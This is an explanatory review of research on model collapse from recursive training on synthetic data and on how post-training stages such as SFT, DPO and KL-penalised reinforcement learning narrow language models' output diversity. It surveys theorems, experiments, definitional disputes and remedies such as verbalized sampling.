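*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) examines how widely the benefits of accumulating data hold. It studies maximum likelihood estimation for general families of distributions, where each generation adds n synthetic samples to all the earlier data. Even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, the error stays within a constant multiple of 1/√n with high probability. This holds for any number of generations, provided n grows with that number, but the growth can be slow, as a power of its logarithm.

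This guarantee requires that the true distribution belong to the family the model can represent, and that every distribution in the family allow the same set of outcomes. Small changes in the parameters must have small, smooth effects, and near the true values every change must have a detectable effect on the data.

Without such conditions, a model can collapse in its second generation even though it keeps all the real data. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first fit is excellent, but it puts a tiny probability on values between 2 and 3. However large n is, there is a fixed probability that one of the n synthetic samples lands there. The model family also includes distributions with an extremely narrow spike in that range, and placing the spike on the stray sample makes the data look far more probable. Maximum likelihood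 therefore selects a spiked distribution, which fits the rest of the data badly. Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and doubt that similar failures could occur without such abrupt changes.

Amin and colleagues found a failure in classification with a standard learner, which picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on all the data so far. Each new label is either the true one or the previous model's prediction. If more than half of the new labels are predictions, wrong labels outnumber right ones wherever the previous model is wrong, and the error can stop falling. This can happen even when the task is only to find the cut-off between two classes on a line. Other learning algorithms avoid the problem at any level of contamination, but Amin and colleagues did not consider how much computation these algorithms need.

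Decisions made before training can also deprive a model of useful information. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a common step in statistics, discarding variables that seem unrelated to the outcome. Labels from earlier models can make a relevant variable look irrelevant, so it is discarded and the final model cannot use it. Keeping old data can prevent this only if the relevant variables still stand out in the pooled data.

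### When real data keeps arriving

People keep writing after AI text appears, and fresh real data changes the results considerably. In the dialect example, if every new sample of 100 texts includes ten fresh human ones, a dialect that has disappeared has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly how much fresh data a Gaussian model needs. All the data accumulates, and the model cannot tell real samples from synthetic ones. If rₜ is the real share of batch t and wₜ is the batch's share of all the data when it arrives, the fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

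r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞

With batches of equal size, wₜ is roughly proportional to 1/t. Any constant share of real data above zero satisfies the condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough, as with a share of about 1/ln t, which is still 7% after a million batches. If the share is 1/√t, which is 0.1% after a million batches, the condition fails and the error levels off above zero.

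Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer proved that when less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of samples, just as it does with purely real data. When more than half is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N²ʳ, where r is the fraction of each new batch that is real. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data at 90% synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

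The error can also rise before it falls. In an example with 20 initial real samples and batches of ten, it first rose by 25% with 90% synthetic data and by 62% with 99%. A developer who watched only the first few generations would see the model getting worse, even though the theorem guarantees eventual convergence.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, obtained a similar guarantee without assuming a particular type of distribution. If the model's error would fall as 1/tᵖ on clean data, then when a share r of the data is real, it falls at least as fast as 1/tᵐ, where m is the smaller of p and r, apart from a logarithmic factor when p = r. They assume that the learning method would converge at the 1/tᵖ rate for every distribution in a broad class, including mixtures of real and synthetic data, and that the fresh data is representative.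 If the fresh data has a constant bias, the models converge to the biased distribution.

These guarantees are consistent with the error floor in *Strong Model Collapse*, which exists because the synthetic data comes from a fixed source that is always wrong by the same amount. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data comes from the current model, which becomes more accurate as real data arrives. Text from an assistant with a persistent habit is more like data from the fixed source, because collecting more of it does not weaken the habit.

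Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. The calculation becomes unstable near the end, so developers stop it slightly early and a little noise remains. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) showed that this persistent error alone causes drift, even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the paper's analysis, each generation learns from a mix of fresh real data and the previous model's output. With 10% fresh data, the models approach a distribution made up of 10% real data blurred once, 9% blurred twice, 8.1% blurred three times, and so on.

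Fine structure disappears first, and nearby peaks can merge. A larger share of fresh data reduces the repeated blurring, but each model still adds some blur by stopping early. Khelifa and colleagues proved that the blur no longer compounds if each generation stops later than the last, so that the remaining noise approaches zero. The guarantee from Wang and colleagues does not apply when the stopping point is fixed, because such a model would not converge to the true distribution even on clean data.

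### Checking synthetic data

Most of these theorems assume that every synthetic sample goes into the training data unchecked. Developers can check samples first by running generated code, verifying a calculation or asking a person to review an answer. Barzilai and Shamir cite three papers showing that even minimal feedback of this kind can greatly reduce the risk of collapse.

If 20% of a model's answers are wrong and a checker removes 90% of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, only 2.4% of the remaining answers are wrong. The next model therefore learns from better data than the first one produced.

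However, a correctness checker that only accepts or rejects texts cannot bring back content the generator no longer produces, such as the missing dialect. A checker biased towards familiar answers can make the loss worse. If it wrongly rejects half of the texts in a dialect that starts at 1%, and each model reproduces the filtered shares exactly, the dialect falls to about 0.03% in five generations. Filters therefore need testing on rare but valid content as well as on errors.

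### How the assumptions compare with real training

Pure replacement is the least realistic assumption. Developers have little reason to throw away old text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's Llama training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Accumulation with fresh real data is closer to how developers collect web pages. The assumption that nobody can separate real from synthetic text fits the web reasonably well, but it fits post-training less well because developers usually know which examples they generated.

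The assumption of faithful copying is harder to defend. Most of the positive results are for generators that reproduce their training data with errors that shrink as the data grows. Assistants are different, because developers deliberately use post-training and sampling settings to change how often each answer appears. Much of the synthetic text on the web therefore comes from sources with lasting biases. Fresh human text may also be less independent than the theorems require if people write it with the help of the same assistants.

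Barzilai and Shamir consider their smoothness conditions at least approximately realistic for neural networks, which normally give every token some probability. The requirement that every parameter change have a detectable effect is more doubtful, because large networks usually contain redundant parameters.

Most of the theory also follows a single line of models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that real models learn from one another's text, so one model's output could restore something another had lost, or pass on a habit. The effect of synthetic data also depends on its type. In the large-scale training runs of *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one round of training on a mixture of natural text and AI-rephrased text did not harm performance, but textbook-style synthetic text often did.

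Finally, most of the guarantees concern the overall error, which can hide the loss of rare content. A model that stopped producing a dialect found in one text per million would differ from the true distribution by one part in a million on a standard measure of distance. Many of the theorems also describe what happens after infinitely many generations, while developers need to know about the next few. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) addresses both problems. It uses measurements from a single generation to estimate the chance that a rare type of output disappears within a set number of generations, when each model is trained on fixed amounts of fresh real data and its predecessor's output.

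## Experiments that train models on model output

The theorems don't show how quickly real neural networks degrade, so researchers have run the training loop with actual models, mostly small ones. They usually measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

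### The first loops

Shumailov and colleagues released the best-known experiment as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block, and trained the next generation of the model on the results. By generation 9, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

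The average results were less dramatic. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov's team mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, the models degraded only slightly. Later models produced more text that was very likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Repeated training on model output therefore narrowed what the models wrote and added errors. When the team penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled.

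The team's use of beam search probably contributed to the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, so many rare continuations would have disappeared in the first round even if the training had been perfect.

Sina Alemohammad's team ran similar loops with image generators in 2023. In one, a face generator called StyleGAN2 learned from real photographs and a growing number of synthetic ones. By the fifth generation, the standard measure of distance between generated and real images had doubled, then it levelled off. According to Barzilai and Shamir's summary of the results, when the team mixed in real images at each generation, collapse was slow or did not happen, depending on how many they added.

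In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories, then trained five more models in sequence, each only on its predecessor's output. The table shows three of their scores, all multiplied by 100. The first is distinct-3, the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences. The other two are the average distance between sentence structures and the average distance between embeddings.

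| Task | Measure | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries | Grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Scientific abstracts | Grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Scientific abstracts | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
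| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories | Grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The first model was fine-tuned only on human text, so recursive training cannot explain the drop from the first column of scores to the second. For stories, that drop accounts for about four-fifths of the total loss of diversity in wording. Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in creative tasks, which is true of grammar but not of wording. Between the first and sixth models, stories lost only 5.6 points of diversity in wording, compared with about 19 for each of the other tasks. Diversity of meaning changed little in any task.

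Guo's team also tried adding new human-written stories to each generation, about one for every four synthetic ones, but this barely slowed the decline. They also tried discarding the 20% of synthetic stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, which made the decline worse, probably because such filters favour common phrasing.

### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation by training language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose over the generations for every model size and sampling temperature. By the eighth generation, the largest model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. Giving the replacement models as much data as the accumulation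 models, all of it synthetic, slowed the degradation but did not stop it.

The "real" stories in this experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a small vocabulary and simple plots, so the experiment is a weak test of whether accumulation preserves the rare content in human writing.

The same team got a less reassuring result with images. They trained a face generator on 200,000 celebrity photographs, and its error rose slowly even under accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

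In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with larger language models. They fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples of helpful answers. Over ten generations, the error rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation.

They also tested a compromise between replacement and full accumulation, because a developer may not be able to afford to train on all the data. The data accumulated, but each model trained on a random sample of fixed size. In five kinds of experiment, including training small language models from scratch, the error was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

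Whether synthetic data helped also depended on how much real data was available. When Kazdan's team had 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones reduced the error. With more real examples, additional synthetic data almost always increased it. Some purely real datasets gave better results than mixed ones with ten times as many real examples. The team filtered the synthetic answers only by a length limit, so the result may not apply to data that a developer has checked for quality.

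Both teams judged their language models mainly by average error, so their results are good evidence against runaway degradation but do not show that the models' outputs stay varied.

### Repetition caused by software

Some of the fastest collapses in these experiments may have come from a software setting called the seed, a number that fixes a program's random draws so that someone can repeat a run. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws if the user sets one seed for the whole batch. If those draws favour "however" as the third word, many unrelated texts will have it there. Training on these texts makes the word more likely, and if the next model uses the same seed, the same draws favour it again.

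Liu and Han tested this on eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 texts written by the previous generation's model. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct in texts from one of the models, StableLM-2-1.6B.

| How the seed was set | Original model | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
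| One seed for all prompts, reused every generation | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| One seed for all prompts, changed every generation | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A separate seed for each prompt | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In four of the runs that reused one seed across prompts, including this one, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts. Giving each prompt its own seed prevents this and takes one line of code.

Recursive training still damaged the models after the fix. Five of the eight drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. Their word diversity stayed high, so tracking only that score would have missed the problem.

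The seed problem cannot explain the *Nature* result, because that experiment used beam search, which makes no random draws. But it casts doubt on other reports of rapid repetition. Liu and Han found signs of the problem in the released data of one peer-reviewed experiment, where three-quarters of the texts from one iteration were repeated about as many times as they would be with a shared seed.

### Eight definitions of collapse

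Researchers can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model collapsed, because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad's team counted any increase in error as collapse, so they saw collapse when the face generator's error doubled and then levelled off. Gerstgrasser's team counted only an increase without limit, so they saw the levelling-off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

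Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 publications for a position paper and found eight definitions of model collapse. They then forecast what would happen to future models, giving more weight to studies whose conditions they considered realistic.

| What counts as collapse | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all, compared with training on real data | None given |
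| Average error grows without limit over the generations | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | None given |
| Error falls differently as the amount of data grows | May happen |
| Whole types of content disappear or blur together | Will happen to an unknown extent |
| Rare content disappears | Will happen to an unknown extent |
| Models produce content that the real data would never contain | None given |

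Some researchers argue that papers on model collapse sometimes switch definitions of the term by accident. In the Gaussian example from *Nature*, the variance shrinks and the distance from the original distribution also grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts away at random, not because the variance shrinks.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the catastrophic predictions mainly because many of them assume that synthetic data replaces real data. They describe a more realistic future in which computing power and datasets grow, data quality improves, and synthetic data accumulates alongside real data while the real share falls. They also question whether some reassuring results are realistic. Two papers show that repeated training on model output can be stable if each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model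 trained that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, in the simple resampling model from the theory, the expected number of generations until only one category is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. But a rare dialect would disappear long before only one category was left, so the calculation is of little use for estimating the loss of diversity. They agree that this loss is a real problem and want researchers to pay more attention to it.

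The forecasts are based on the team's own judgement of what is realistic, and several team members also worked on the accumulation experiments that support that judgement. Even so, pure replacement is clearly unrealistic.

Other researchers see more danger in small amounts of synthetic data. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities whose languages have little training data, warns that a synthetic share of around 1% can change how models improve with scale. It argues that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small collection of real text, and that these communities are least able to collect more. The effect of a 1% share can be very small in the regression model, but the argument about languages with little data does not depend on that figure.

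*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. That is true in a closed loop, where models train only on model output. But a developer can return to an archive of human text, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies have already collected one. An archive doesn't include slang or events that appeared after it was collected, so it protects older rare content better than recent rare content.

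Researchers agree more on this than the strongest statements suggest. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the 2025 position paper, told Communications of the ACM that minorities could disappear entirely from models' output, but that researchers have not studied this well.

### Dividing the data among several models

All these loops follow a single line of models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models resists collapse better than a single model. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125M and fine-tuned each copy on its own part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. They ran ten rounds and repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They scored each setup by its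 average perplexity on human-written test text, across all models and rounds.

A single model did best over the first three rounds for OPT-125M and the first two for GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best in both families. The group of sixteen started badly but improved over time. With the larger OPT-350M, sixteen models did best over ten rounds, but sixteen was the largest number tested, so the optimum could be higher.

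Hodel and West explain this by comparing the training data with the model that learns from it. Further training helps if the data represents human text better than the model does, and does harm if the data represents it worse. The harm is greater for larger models.

At the start all the data is human-written, so one model trained on all of it has an advantage over sixteen that each train on a small part. In later rounds, a single model trains only on its own output, which repeats its mistakes and contains little new information. When several models have trained on different articles, the output of each can still contain information that is new to the others. Each model also trains on less of the degraded data, which limits the damage. Because dividing the data hurts performance early and helps later, the best number of models rises with the number of rounds.

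Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in every round reduced perplexity, especially for the single model. Both this change and raising the sampling temperature had little effect on which number of models was best.

Part of the benefit may come from training each model on a smaller amount of bad data. The main experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of having different models, because adding models always reduced the data per model. Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that no single factor, including the amount of data, fully explained the results. They measured how well the models predicted human text, not how varied the models' outputs were. Since every model learned from the same shuffled pool, the models could have become more alike while their scores improved.

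The number four is specific to this experiment. Commercial developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so models from four companies may provide much less diversity than four models first trained on separate articles. Hodel and West suggest measuring how much deployed models disagree and treating strong similarity as a warning sign.

### How closely the loops resemble developers' practice

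Developers use much more synthetic data than these experiments did, and they use it differently. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework for generating synthetic data, and one of the guides it cites is about producing trillions of tokens. NVIDIA also uses synthetic personas, which are descriptions of invented people designed to match real-world distributions, in training its Nemotron models. Asking a model to write from the viewpoints of many personas may produce more varied text than repeating one plain prompt. However, matching a population's ages and occupations does not guarantee matching its opinions or ways of writing.

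Developers can also select the best outputs. Yunzhen Feng, who has worked on the theory of collapse, told Communications of the ACM about using a model's own confidence scores to remove weak texts or choose the best of several attempts. Using several models as judges, or adding human ratings and fixed rules, can improve the selection. Selecting for quality should reduce errors, but Guo's filter shows that it can also reduce variety.

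Collapse arises when each step depends on the output of the last, and many uses of synthetic data involve no such loop. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, says collapse is not a danger when developers use synthetic data only once, for example to add rare cases to a set of medical images. A single round can still hurt performance, as training on textbook-style synthetic text often did.

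The loops are a better model of what happens when developers collect web pages without knowing who or what wrote them. LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, already contained pictures from several earlier generations of models. But people choose what to post on the web, which Gal considers a natural form of quality control. The web also contains new human work and output from many models, whereas most of the experiments recycle one model's output on a narrow task.

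When researchers fine-tune each generation from a fresh copy of the same base model, as Guo's team did, the copy keeps everything the base model learned in its original training. This could hide losses that would appear if the base model itself had learned from synthetic text. Gerstgrasser's team avoided this problem by training from scratch, but with models thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

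None of these papers identifies a released model that collapsed because of synthetic training data, and Gal does not consider collapse an imminent disaster. Newer models are clearly more capable than older ones even though synthetic text has become common. This is good evidence against a catastrophic rise in error, but much weaker evidence that models retain rare content, since a model can improve at mathematics and programming while losing a dialect.

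Outsiders could look for narrowing in a series of released models using a score that needs only the models' outputs. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose such a score in *SIGMA*. It is based on the eigenvalues of output embeddings and falls sharply if the outputs stop varying in some direction. But post-training can also narrow a model's answers, and a falling score would not show whether post-training or synthetic data was responsible. To separate the two, researchers would need base models trained with and without synthetic data, but Diyi Yang of Stanford points out that the largest models' training details and intermediate versions are mostly not public.

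## How post-training narrows a model's answers

The post-training that turns a base model into an assistant has up to three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example conversations, and in preference training it learns from judgements about which answers are better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

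Researchers first suspected that preference training caused the narrowing. In 2023 Robert Kirk's team compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and found that preference training helped models handle unfamiliar prompts but made their output less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the loss appeared both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

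### How a small reward gap becomes a large one

If training did nothing but raise the average reward, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this destroys the model's range. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the model as it was before this stage:

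objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. The odds between two answers are therefore their original odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

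Suppose the reference model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a thief, and the river's reward is higher by 0.5. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the optimal odds in favour of the river are exp(5), or about 148 to 1. If β is 0.5, they are only 2.7 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of just 0.1 gives odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1. Better optimisation would not help, because the narrow distribution is the optimum of the objective the developer chose.

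*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same penalty prevents mode collapse, but in the weaker sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. This is true even at odds of 148 to 1, where someone who asked fifty times would still have a 71% chance of never seeing the thief.

Automatic checks often give every correct answer the same reward. The gap is then zero, and the formula predicts that correct answers keep their original proportions, so a rare but valid method stays rare. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for writing either 1 or 2. With standard training, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts that both numbers would keep their original shares, so the training process probably added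 some narrowing of its own.

A rarer answer can overtake a common one if its reward is higher and β is low enough. If the river starts with a probability of 80%, the thief starts with 15%, and the thief's reward is higher by 0.25, the two become equally likely when β is about 0.15. At higher values of β the river remains more likely, and at much lower values the thief has almost all the probability.

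GX-Chen and colleagues show that, for flexible models, the strength of the penalty and the gaps in reward matter more than the penalty's mathematical form. This makes the simpler account in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) unreliable for those models. In that account, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tends to spread probability over all the main kinds of answer in its target, while reinforcement learning can settle on one.

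### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

None of this explains why raters would prefer a river to an equally good thief. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, a human preference for familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

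Only the first factor distinguishes between equally good answers, and any positive α sharpens it. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which favours the river over the thief and the weaver exactly as lowering the temperature to 0.5 did in the earlier example. Here, though, the change is in the model itself.

To test for the bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. The evidence that α is positive is strong, but the estimates cannot simply be used in the formula with a typical β, because they come from a different rating scale and from probabilities averaged per token. Familiar answers may also have been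 clearer, which would be a real advantage and not a bias.

Base models often already prefer the same answers as released models, which fits the sharpening account. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 released models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees and tools, and then examined several open base models. Given about six of the leading answers in a category, each base model ranked the released models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that share, though it made the favourite more probable in the largest model.

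### Which stage loses the most

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage, so researchers can measure which stages reduce diversity. The table gives the diversity that remained after each stage as a percentage of the base model's. The measures differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Source and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
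|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Karouzos and colleagues, embedding distance on 15 tasks | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | The same | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Zhang, Yu and colleagues, embedding distance of poems | 46 | 24 | not given |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Parikh, entropy of one-word answers | 42 | 36 | 34 |
| OLMo 3 7B | The same | 62 | 49 | 47 |
| Tülu 3 8B | The same | 75 | 73 | 77 |

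SFT has the largest effect in every row, but the second row is misleading. The Think model's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models. The developer then built the Instruct model from the Think model after SFT, using examples from a wider range of sources. Diversity fell to 38% after the first SFT, rose to 62% after the second and dropped to 39% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues recommend learning from more teachers when variety matters. Their comparison supports this but does not isolate the effect of more teachers, because the Instruct model also had an extra round of training.

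Part of the drop at SFT comes from learning to answer at all, since base models often ramble. Parikh's "Pick a word" example is harder to explain that way. The 32B base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after SFT the word was its top choice, at 14%. That share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, though a synthetic random-word tool in the tool-use examples returned it more often than any other word.

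Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing to DPO instead. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and counted how often all ten fell into one group. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, this happened on 0% of questions before post-training, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This measure detects only complete agreement. It would not change if a model's answers shrank from eight groups to three, so Liu's result does not rule out a large loss of diversity at SFT.

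Post-training can also make wording more varied while ideas narrow. On creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. When they turned off the reasoning that the Think model writes before it answers, accuracy dropped sharply on difficult tasks but diversity did not recover, so the reasoning step was not causing the narrowing.

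### The effect of the chat template

An assistant's software wraps each request in a chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Post-training includes these markers in millions of examples, and they seem to trigger the narrow behaviour the model learned from those examples. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five post-trained models with and without the template on nine tasks. Removing the template increased diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons. In one set of short stories by Llama 3 8B, the average embedding distance between stories doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones or with plain speaker labels recovered only part of the variety.

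Removing the template also made the model perform worse. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the template and then used it without one, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Another copy, which they trained without a template from the start, had similar diversity and scored 44% and 31% on the same tests, so much of the drop came from the mismatch between training and use. That copy did worse at programming, though, and users of commercial assistants usually cannot remove the template.

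### Identical answers and false confidence

One common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers disagree. This fails if the model repeats one answer whether or not it is right. Liu's main test collected ten answers to each of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu compared their spelling, and for 79% when Liu compared their embeddings.

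On such questions the disagreement is always zero, so the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one is exactly 50%. Using the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens raised this figure only to 60%. On school mathematics, these probabilities reached 72%. There, answering only the half of the questions with the most confident tokens raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, but choosing the shortest answers gave 96.0%.

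The 40% figure is unlikely to hold generally. Liu used small models, mostly in compressed form. On 200 of the questions, the rate of complete agreement was 28.5% for the post-trained Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base model, but only 0.5% to 5.5% for four other post-trained models. Answer length may also matter. In a test with 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8% when the answer limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but in another test with 200 questions, the rate was still 33.5% at the longer limit.

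Voting also helps less when a model's answers are less varied. Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, which raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison used two models that were both about 49% accurate on algebra. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On the questions about misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

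### How much of the loss is bad answers

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong or incoherent. Suppose a base model writes ten answers, but five are unusable and the other five contain only two good ideas between them. An assistant that writes ten usable answers containing three good ideas could score lower on diversity while giving the user more to choose from. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Shypula's team that found preference-trained models can have more diversity among their high-quality outputs.

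On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos's team compared the loss of diversity among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another, where almost all the lost diversity was among programs that did not work.

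Stories can't be checked for correctness. The Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons judged by a language model, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Models that skipped SFT and DPO kept all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. On contested social and political questions, the Think model lost 78% of its diversity, and the missing views can't be counted as corrected errors. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes efficient code, where narrowing helps, from opinions, where it is dangerous.

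*Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern's website, notes that post-training often makes the default answer much better. This gives developers a reason to tolerate the loss of diversity.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to change the request. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The theory is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests. On poems, Tülu 3 70B after DPO retained about 67% of its base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests.

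The basic version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking for too many answers at once lowered it further. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasoned first or continued over several turns, avoided the drop and sometimes improved quality in larger models.

Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for several answers. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, scored 3.01. The gap between the last two was larger for poems, at 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers on tasks such as listing members of a category. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87% with probabilities,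 while Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%.

More varied output also makes better training data. Zhang and Yu's team had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then trained smaller models on the problems. Average accuracy was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from direct requests, but rose to 36.1% with basic verbalized sampling and 37.5% with the multi-turn version.

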